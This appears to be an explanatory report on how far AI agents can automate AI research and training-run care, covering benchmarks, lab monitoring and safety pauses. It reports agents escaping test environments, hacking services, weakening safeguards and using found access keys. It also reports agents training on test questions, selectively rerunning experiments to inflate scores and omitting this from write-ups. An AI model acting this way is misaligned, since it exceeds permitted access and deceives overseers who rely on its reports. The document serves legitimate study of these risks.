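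Another approach, which takes less compute, trains a second model to judge the intermediate steps. Zhang warns against treating this model's predictions as measurements of what a step contributed unless someone has checked them against real continuations. Such checks are hardest in research, where feedback is slow.

Developers can also give the agent small rewards for useful steps. This provides more feedback but also gives the agent more to exploit. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents received a reward of 0.02 for each message they sent during certain phases, and one learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which brought no reward. Verma handled a similar problem by making the smaller rewards depend on a correct final result. This limits cheating, but the agent learns less from failed attempts.

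Another option is on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a stronger model gives feedback on each token. Verma turned to it after a 14-billion-weight model failed to learn how to fix bugs in full software projects. Training collapsed at first. It was stable after five more versions, but the tasks were still too hard for the model. Verma also cites Alibaba's Qwen team, which used this method to reach a leading maths score with about a tenth of the compute that RL needed. Because the method needs a stronger teacher, it is more useful for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them.

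Time horizons on METR's tasks have kept growing, so none of these difficulties has stopped progress on long tasks so far. Because of them, though, progress is easiest where a program can check intermediate results and restart from a saved state, as is often possible in programming. In a two-week project to improve a training recipe, checking and restarting both take a lot of compute, because each continuation may require a training run.

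### Pausing training for safety

People can also stop a run that is working as designed, as OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked four other services.

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had also compromised its research systems. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the new safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

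On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it limited where Astra could run. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

OpenAI halted training of its most capable models again in September, after an internal research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

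A more skilled research agent wouldn't remove the reason for these pauses, because OpenAI made them to keep control of models whose behaviour it couldn't yet vouch for. Its new monitoring system automates much of the work, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, but it alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

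## How much of the care of a training run can AI agents take over?

Ordinary software without a language model already handles much of the care of a training run. It restarts the run after a crash, and it can reuse settings from small test models so that nobody has to tune them on the large one. Agents are now taking over some of the remaining work, mostly monitoring runs and tracking down faults.

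### What ordinary software already handles

Automatic recovery follows a fixed routine. Every machine regularly signals that it is working. If a signal stops, the software halts the run, tests the machines, swaps the faulty one for a spare and reloads the latest checkpoint. Even the choice of how often to save a checkpoint is a calculation. If saving stalls training for *δ* minutes and the run fails every *M* minutes on average, the run loses least time when it saves about every

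$$\sqrt{2\delta M}$$

minutes, a formula that John Young published in 1974. With a six-second stall and Llama 3's 3.1 hours between interruptions, that means saving every six minutes. With an interruption every half hour, it means every two and a half.

Settings are harder to automate, because the best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. The reason lies in the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token. A layer of width *n* computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of *n* inputs:

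$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

Adam, the most common kind of training algorithm, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate *η*, however large or small the gradient is. All these changes push the output in the same useful direction, so on similar text they add up instead of cancelling:

$$\Delta y_i \approx n \, \eta \, |x|$$

Here |*x*| is the typical size of an input. At the same learning rate, a network twice as wide therefore has its outputs moved twice as far by every update, and a rate that suits the small model can make the large one unstable. The remedy is to divide the learning rate by the increase in width:

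$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}$$

If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, a model 32 times wider, with a width of 8,192, should use 0.000125. The starting weights need a smaller correction because they are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of the width. They need to be about 5.7 times smaller in the wide model. The weights that turn a token into its first internal representation need no correction, because each token uses only its own row of them and there is no sum over the width.

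Yang, Hu and colleagues worked out a full set of these rules in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million weights, transferred its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, and got better results than those published for GPT-3 at that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

Transferring settings from a small model removes much of the adjustment during the run, because engineers can find bad settings on the small model first. Meta's engineers learned that OPT-175B's learning rate was too high when the loss diverged in the full-size run, on 992 chips. A team that transfers its settings can try a hundred learning rates beforehand and then keep the chosen schedule throughout the run.

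However, the theory covers width, and large models usually also have more layers, use bigger batches and train on far more text. Longer training tends to favour a lower learning rate. Yang, Hu and colleagues also excluded settings that stop a model from memorising its training data, because the right values depend on the amount of data. A learning rate that gives a good loss may still not give a stable run. Two K2-Horizon models with almost the same recipe needed very different numbers of rollbacks.

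Engineers can also forecast the final loss from small runs, which gives them something to compare the large run with. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes fitting a curve of this form:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

*C* is the compute used, *c* is the limit below which more compute cannot reduce the loss, and *b* is negative, so the loss falls towards *c* as compute increases. The runs used to fit the formula had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the formula predicted GPT-4's loss accurately.

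For example, suppose the loss has a floor of 1.70, and three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, end with losses of 2.50, 2.34 and 2.21. The part above the floor shrinks by 20% each time, so a run with a thousand times the compute of the largest should end at about 1.96. If it is clearly heading for 2.05, something is wrong, even if the curve looks smooth. Hugging Face's engineers caught SmolLM3's faulty starting weights through a similar comparison with a smaller predecessor.

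The forecast is accurate enough to reveal a serious bug but not to settle finer questions. If the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 19% instead of 20% at each of the three remaining steps, the final loss is 1.97, half a percent higher than forecast. In the training recipe example, the agent had to decide whether to believe an improvement of that size from its new data mixture.

### What agents do inside AI companies

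Epoch AI's list of research tasks divides AI R&D into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running includes monitoring runs (catching problems as they emerge and getting the run back on course), keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch rated every task itself, but company records are more informative because the ratings date from June and Epoch called them quite subjective.

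OpenAI sorted the text its agents wrote into Epoch's categories. Monitoring was among the kinds of work that grew most between January and August, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The amount of text is a crude measure, since an agent that reads a log every few minutes can write a lot without finding anything. But researchers' behavior also suggests that the agents helped. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those questions had gone instead.

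Between 1 August and 18 October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded without human intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

The 79% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often something was wrong. If 70% of the runs had no problems and the agents correctly reported none, they would need to catch only 30% of the problems in the other runs to reach 79% overall. This assumes OpenAI counts an uneventful watch as a success, which seems natural but may not be how its classifier works. The share of problems that agents catch would be more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a run to them overnight.

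False alarms also matter. An agent that checks a run every half hour makes 1,440 checks in a month. If it wrongly reports a fault in 1% of them, it raises about 14 false alarms. These are a nuisance if the agent can only send messages, but an agent that responds by rolling back the run throws away good work each time.

The low figure for inference code matters for training too, because reinforcement learning uses such code to generate the model's attempts and can fail if that code doesn't match the training program. An agent that is good at noticing a falling reward could still be bad at fixing the software responsible.

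Anthropic has applied Epoch's scale to its own work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that labs report three things, including the share of AI R&D that AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude rated it.

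In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading the work corresponds to level 4 on Epoch's scale. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction, or higher. None of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5, full autonomy.

Both the investigator and the rater were Claude, so they could share a mistaken idea of how much Claude contributes. The sample may also over-represent work that leaves a written record. A researcher who spends an afternoon wondering whether a result is real may write one line about it, whereas an agent's debugging leaves pages. Still, these biases couldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months unless they also changed a lot in that time.

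AI agents seem further from taking over the analysis of experiments than from taking over running them. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also failed at analysis when it misread the missing answers in Epoch's pilot experiment.

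### From noticing a fault to repairing it

A fault in a run has to be noticed before anyone can diagnose it, and even a correct diagnosis may not suggest a repair that engineers will accept. The best public figures on how far agents get come from ChatGPT itself, not from training. OpenAI has its coding agent, Codex, investigate changes that make the service slower. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) combines OpenAI's own account with figures that the company's performance team gave to VentureBeat. They cover a little over three months:

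| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Investigations | more than 1,700 |
| Cause found | more than 600 |
| Fix proposed | about 400 |
| Shipped fixes that matched or drew on an agent's suggestion | about 50 |
| Shipped exactly as the agent wrote it | about 15 |

The agents found a cause in a bit more than a third of the investigations and proposed a fix for about two thirds of the causes. Engineers then used fewer than one proposal in 25 as written. Some of the other proposals may have been good but late, or may have worked in a way the engineers didn't want to maintain, so the last row doesn't measure how many fixes were correct. It does suggest that the agents helped mainly by diagnosing problems. Finding the cause of a slowdown is often the longest part of the job, so a diagnosis saves an engineer time even if they write the fix from scratch.

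Training faults are often harder to fix than a slow service. Engineers can usually reproduce the slowdown and see within minutes whether a fix helps, but a fix for loss spikes can take days to judge.

For some faults, though, agents would be well suited to finding the cause. If a new model does worse than its predecessor because of one of 16 changes to the recipe, an agent can undo half the changes, test, and keep halving the list until it finds the cause, which takes four short runs. The method fails if two changes cause trouble only in combination. It is also impractical if the difference appears only after hundreds of billions of tokens, because every test is then an expensive run.

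In an example from Anthropic, as retold by The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's decision may have taken a minute. This is a 4 on Epoch's scale, and it would stay a 4 as long as Anthropic wanted someone to approve the repairs, however good they became.

### Agents that train a model themselves

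Some developers let agents run whole experiments. In March 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax described how its M2.7 model helps with reinforcement learning. A researcher discusses an idea with the agent, which prepares the data, launches the experiment, watches it, reads the logs, and fixes and retests the code when something breaks. The researcher makes the important decisions. MiniMax estimated that the model handled 30% to 50% of this workflow, but didn't publish a breakdown showing which parts people still did.

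*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well an agent can improve a small model without a researcher's help. The agent gets ten hours on one H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip), a model that has only been pretrained, and a benchmark on which to raise its score. It has to find training data, choose a method and carry out the training. The best agent in the original paper produced models that averaged 23.2%, whereas the versions released by the models' developers averaged 51.1%.

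That comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because the developers had far more compute and time. But it also favors them, because an agent could train a model for a single benchmark while the developers needed one that was good at many tasks. An agent could beat the developers when the target was narrow enough. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to use software tools, and that model scored 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

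Agents also cheated. Some trained on the test questions, some downloaded a finished model that someone else had trained, and some used access keys they found to generate data without permission. A human team would have to read the logs to catch this, since the final score would look excellent. The agents in that paper are several generations old, so their average scores are weak evidence of what current agents could do. However, METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that cheating persists in newer agents.

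Ten hours on one chip is also tiny compared with the runs that matter. The OpenRSI Index, led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and a laboratory at Amazon, is meant to test agents on work closer to real model development. An agent tries to improve a recipe that people designed, and a fixed checking program scores the result relative to that recipe. The sample tasks allow 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run and cover pretraining, reinforcement learning on a model with 122 billion weights, and training an image generator on 10 million pictures.

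In the pretraining task, the agent designs a training algorithm and tries to beat AdamH, the one in the starting recipe. It can test its designs on six models, ranging from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. Training all six once takes about 3,600 chip-hours, and the largest accounts for more than four fifths of that. If the allowance of 18,432 chip-hours has to cover everything, the agent can test only five designs on all six models, or about 240 on just the three smallest. Like the agent in the training recipe example, it therefore has to judge which improvements on small models will carry over to larger ones.

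This makes the index a better test of judgement than most, but it is too early to learn much from it. Version 0.1 is a preview, and OpenRSI warns that the sample tasks may still change, so any score on them is provisional. The project is also still looking for sponsors to provide compute. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a single attempt at the pretraining task would cost about $37,000, and it would take more than one attempt to tell whether an agent did well through skill or luck.

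### Who decides whether to continue

OpenAI wrote in September that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts overseeing model training as engineering, separate from research. That classification makes sense for replacing machines and reading logs, but deciding whether to abandon a run is more like research, because the evidence is ambiguous and it may never become clear whether the run was worth finishing.

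Part of the decision is arithmetic. Take a run that lasts *T* days. On day *d*, someone suspects a fault that would make the finished model useless, and thinks the fault is real with probability *p*. Restarting a healthy run throws away *d* days of work. Continuing a ruined one wastes the remaining *T − d*. Restarting is the better choice if

$$p\,(T - d) > (1 - p)\,d, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{d}{T}$$

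So the further a run has got, the stronger the suspicion needed to justify restarting it. SmolLM3's engineers started again one trillion tokens into an 11-trillion-token run. By this rule, any chance of a fatal fault above 9% would have justified that decision. At ten trillion tokens, they would have needed to be 91% sure. Real faults rarely ruin a model completely, and going back to a checkpoint often takes less compute than starting again, but the same trade-off applies.

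An agent can do this sum as well as anyone, but it is unclear whether anyone should trust its estimate of *p*. A month on 100,000 chips costs $144 million at $2 per chip-hour, so an error of judgement in either direction can cost tens of millions. An agent's record on such decisions is also hard to check, because there are so few of them. If agents are right 90% of the time and people 80%, it takes about a hundred decisions from each to show that difference at two standard errors. OpenAI's agents handled that many ChatGPT slowdowns in a week, but a company that trains a few large models a year might need decades to accumulate enough decisions, and it would seldom learn what would have happened if it had decided differently.

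Experiments on smaller runs would help, since developers could plant faults in them and see what agents recommend. Nothing about the decision makes it permanently impossible for a language model. But even if agents built a better record, developers would still have to decide how much authority to give them over a run. An agent that can stop training, change the data or restart with new settings can also do damage, by mistake or deliberately, and the model being trained may be its own successor. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

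Companies therefore limit what agents may do, though automated systems do nearly all the checking. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, a monitoring system examines agents' actions before they take effect. In August it handled more than a billion decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to a person.

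A person or company also has to answer for the outcome. California, for example, sued OpenAI over what it said were at least 80 escapes by AI agents from their test environments. An executive who approves a run can lose their job or have to testify, so they have a reason to ask awkward questions first. No one has found a way to give an agent a comparable stake, and a company that let an agent decide would still be liable for the decision.

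None of this requires a person to approve every restart. The K2-Horizon team let a simple program roll back its largest model without human approval, and a company could give agents similar authority within a budget. For example, an agent might be allowed to discard up to six hours of training, which would cost about $1.2 million on 100,000 chips, but have to wake an engineer before discarding more.

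## Can AI agents carry out a whole AI research project?

In 2026 several groups gave agents whole research projects, from finding an idea to reporting the results, and left them to work for days. The projects ranged in difficulty from improving a score on one fixed measure to answering questions that no score could settle.

### Improving one number

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. Entrants change things such as the network's design and the training algorithm. METR (2026) notes that some of their work has been used in leading models. One example is Muon, the training algorithm Moonshot used for Kimi K2. By April 2026, the contest had credited four recent records to AI agents.

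One branch of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Entrants may change little except the training algorithm, its schedules, the starting weights and some settings. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs by 18 models on this task. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and worked without internet access or human guidance. It began with a script that reached the target loss of 3.28 in 3,290 steps, and it had information that a better method existed. People had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, which the contest had not yet accepted.

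Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with a recipe that needed 2,726 steps. Prime Intellect reports this as 81.7%, which is the share of the gap between the starting script and the human record that Fable 5 closed:

$$\frac{3{,}290 - 2{,}726}{3{,}290 - 2{,}600} = \frac{564}{690} \approx 0.817$$

Fable 5's recipe is only about 5% slower than the human one, so 82% can sound too low. But the last 126 steps may be much harder to find than the first 564, in which case 82% overstates how much of the work Fable 5 did.

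| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at best | Agent's working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

The working times differ because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. Small differences in the ranking could therefore be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is far too large for that.

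Most models found similar ideas, and what separated them was how they tested those ideas. The loss varies from run to run because training starts from random weights. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times on fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose that margin so that luck alone would succeed about one time in a thousand, which corresponds to 3.1 standard errors. The standard deviation of a single run is therefore about

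$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{8} \times \frac{3.28 - 3.27859}{3.1} \approx 0.0013$$

If a change really lowers the loss by 0.001, an agent that compares one run with the change to one run without it will see the change do worse 29% of the time. This falls to 17% with three runs of each and 6% with eight.

Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried combining changes that made results worse individually but helped together. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent realized it could compare two recipes on the same seed, which removes most of the noise.

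None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this is a limit of the models or of the contest, which rewards small improvements. In a similar contest for image classifiers, Fable exploited the rules, but it also found a technique that was missing from the contest's public records. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, four of its five runs used some form of training on smaller images first. Entrants in contests with larger images had done this for years, so Fable transferred an existing idea rather than inventing one.

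Agents have improved quickly at this kind of task. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known improvements to nanoGPT even with detailed hints. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026, agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps on the step-counting branch, reaching 2,930 after about 14,000 chip-hours. Fable 5 then reached 2,726 steps with about 1,700 chip-hours, though it may have learned some of the earlier tricks from its training data.

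### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI agents can produce an invention instead of a series of small gains. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training technique, a way of improving a model after pretraining. The technique had to beat a strong existing method, and Epoch compared the improvement with that of a recent human invention the models had never seen. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from finding ideas to analysing the results.

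The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could also have succeeded with a different new technique that improved results as much.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. However, its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from practices outside the task. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

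Both models reported better results than their methods justified. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. If a useless method's scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will show a gain of about 1.5 points on average, and the best of fifty about 2.2. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule is largely meant to prevent this, because agents in its earlier experiments had abused repeated sampling to pass the statistical test.

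The models' written reasoning showed that they knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them briefly, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, but they aren't sure how much was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

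The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Few individual sentences were false, so a reader who checked only whether each sentence was true might have missed the problem. Finding it required reading the training logs and the models' reasoning.

Owen and Bye argue that the need for such checking makes AI less valuable in research. This need matters much less on tasks where a person can quickly see whether something helped. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. So although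 Fable 5 invented nothing useful by itself, it helped people considerably on a task with a clear measure.

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished its report. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Epoch could test whether they were able to make the idea work but no longer whether they would have had it themselves. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO", but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and dropped it after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

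So having the right idea was not enough. A paper rarely includes every detail that makes a method work, so people who had only the text might also fail. But Fable 5.1's attempt suggests a more specific weakness. It had good reason to believe the method worked, because a paper had reported that it did, but it treated its failed experiments as evidence that the method was wrong rather than that its code was.

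Researchers have reported large gains on similar tasks with other systems. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), software ran large numbers of model-written ideas in parallel and kept improving on the most successful. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the GRPO baseline. A gain over a baseline depends a lot on how good the baseline was, so Epoch's comparison with a particular human result is useful. The two studies also tested different things, because the software controlled the search in the earlier one, whereas Epoch's agents had to choose how to search.

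### Answering an open question

A researcher who investigates why something happens, or whether something is possible, may have no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They had an agent investigate the main question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the agent's write-up. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the papers were unpublished, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

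One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off if a change in new data made the model less accurate, but not if the change was harmless.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens and a smaller budget for renting chips. It could use the internet, delegate work to other agents and request reviews from AI tools. Kirgis and colleagues intervened to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

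The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions before the experiment, and nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The collaborators' predictions about the research itself were more accurate. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

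Both reviewers rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand", and thought the agent had picked the main traits by hand without a good reason. The results seemed to follow from choices the agent had made after the fact.

In the alarm paper, the agent made a logical mistake. It tried six signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed a different alarm, which beat two published ones on artificial data. On real data, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen thought the alarm was nearly identical to earlier methods.

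Both papers were also hard to read and ran over the page limit, which would have disqualified them from the conference. A few of their findings interested the reviewers. Models trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour sometimes start to misbehave more widely, and one agent found that training on only the style of such examples didn't have this effect.

### What went wrong

Weak ideas explain less of this than one might expect. Both reviewers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The ideas got worse after the first experiments failed, and Africa observed that they "grew narrower and less interesting" with each one the agent discarded. In the speedrun, too, nearly every model found the winning ideas, but only a few made good use of them. The exception is InnovationEval, where neither model came up with anything both new and useful.

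Poor choice of experiments did more damage. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study tested ambitious hypotheses on small datasets they had written by hand or generated artificially, then treated a negative result as final. Because they started with the boldest hypothesis, they eliminated the best ideas first and were left with the weakest. The weaker models in the speedrun made the same mistake when they dropped an idea after one noisy run. This failure of judgement would also spoil a one-day project.

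Giving up early is the clearest failure of long-horizon planning. The agent working on the personality question had set aside 42 hours to explore three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the alarm question rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both agents finished with about 60% of their token budget unused, even though they could check the budget at any time and their own reviews still recommended rejection.

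When the agents reviewed their own work, they never recommended acceptance, and they noted many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. But they listed these problems among many minor ones, and responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI reviewer. A person who kept getting the same verdict might have started again with a different approach. The agents could have handed the question to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

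Fable 5 kept improving its speedrun recipe for more than eight days, so agents can keep going on a long project. It helped that the loss showed whether each change had worked and that the scaffold repeated the instruction to continue whenever a model got stuck. Kirgis and colleagues tried a similar loop when they repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try out hypotheses and had too little left to test the chosen one properly. A loop can stop an agent from quitting, but the agent still has to plan its budget.

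Some failures come from forgetting. The agents acknowledged the rules on exploration time and paper length early on but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think the instructions were lost when the scaffold compressed the agents' context. This is mainly a problem of execution, and better notes might fix it.

Unreliable reporting has little to do with planning. GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns in Epoch's test, but in the repeat of the alarm project it recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant reward hacking in the main runs. Agents working under the main agent misreported results five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. Epoch's agents had a number to beat and ways to inflate it, while a negative result was acceptable for the others, which is probably one reason for the difference. Prime Intellect's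 monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports from a contest that also had a number to beat but set strict rules for claiming a record.

Some of the same weaknesses appeared in older benchmarks. *InnovatorBench* reports impatience, poor resource management and overreliance on template-like reasoning in models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. These problems have therefore outlasted at least one generation of models, even though the engineering improved greatly.

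### How much can so few projects show?

Kirgis and colleagues tested two research questions, and InnovationEval so far covers one invention. Agents that could answer half of such questions well would still have a one-in-four chance of failing both. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the sample is small, but point out that the failures were much the same in all five of their runs, including two pilots and the repeat with Sol, and that neither paper was borderline. This is good evidence of how agents fail, but two questions are too few to establish how often they do.

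Agents performed similarly on a larger benchmark of scored tasks, *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests how well they can improve AI training algorithms. Across 290 results from six models, the average score was 0.166, compared with 0.1 for returning the original code unchanged. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. About 43% of the results were worse than the original code.

Larger budgets might have helped. The researchers behind the two original papers spent far more time and computing power on them. Kirgis and colleagues reply that those researchers helped set the budget for a single question from each paper, that the agents didn't use all of it, and that the reviewers complained about which experiments the agents ran, not how many. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. The reply from Kirgis and colleagues is convincing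 for the open questions but weaker for tasks with a score, since working for another week let Fable 5 double the share of the speedrun gap it had closed.

A fair comparison would also count what people cost. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents at improving something. By this standard, an agent could be the better choice for a small budget even if people would achieve more with a large one. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun takes roughly $2,500 of human labour.

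InnovationEval is a hard test because it compares the agents' inventions with SDPO, a published success, and researchers try and abandon many methods for each one that succeeds. A skilled person given 3,000 GPU-hours and told to invent something equally good would probably fail too. The result shows that agents can't reliably produce a good invention on request, but it doesn't show how far they are behind people, because no people did the same task under the same conditions. Epoch plans to repeat the test with other inventions.

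Shadow evaluations have a related problem, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method anyway because anonymous review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. AI-generated papers had already passed anonymous review at a workshop and at a major conference in 2025, but a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that others can judge them. In AI as Normal Technology's essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it.

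The models in all these studies now have successors. Opus 4.8 was well behind Fable 5 on the speedrun. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, which they say Anthropic had deliberately limited for advanced AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's score in InnovationEval. The repeat with Sol shows that the failures weren't specific to one model or scaffold, but it doesn't show that they will last. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

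Such tests are hard to keep up to date. Once a paper is public, the next models may learn it in training, as happened with SDPO. Each new round therefore needs unpublished work, and a shadow evaluation also needs experts who will spend days on a review. As of October, GPT-6 Astra's result on SDPO was the best available evidence about a newer model. Astra got further with a known idea than its predecessors had got without one, but the result doesn't show whether Astra could have found the idea itself.

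## How much do these limits hold back autonomous AI development?

The agents in those tests had to do their research alone. Inside AI companies, researchers choose the questions and throw out bad results, so agents can speed up research a great deal even if they can't finish a project themselves. The size of the speedup is hard to estimate because the companies control most of the evidence. METR got the closest look so far in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data.

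### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

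METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that most of the METR team held this view, but not all.

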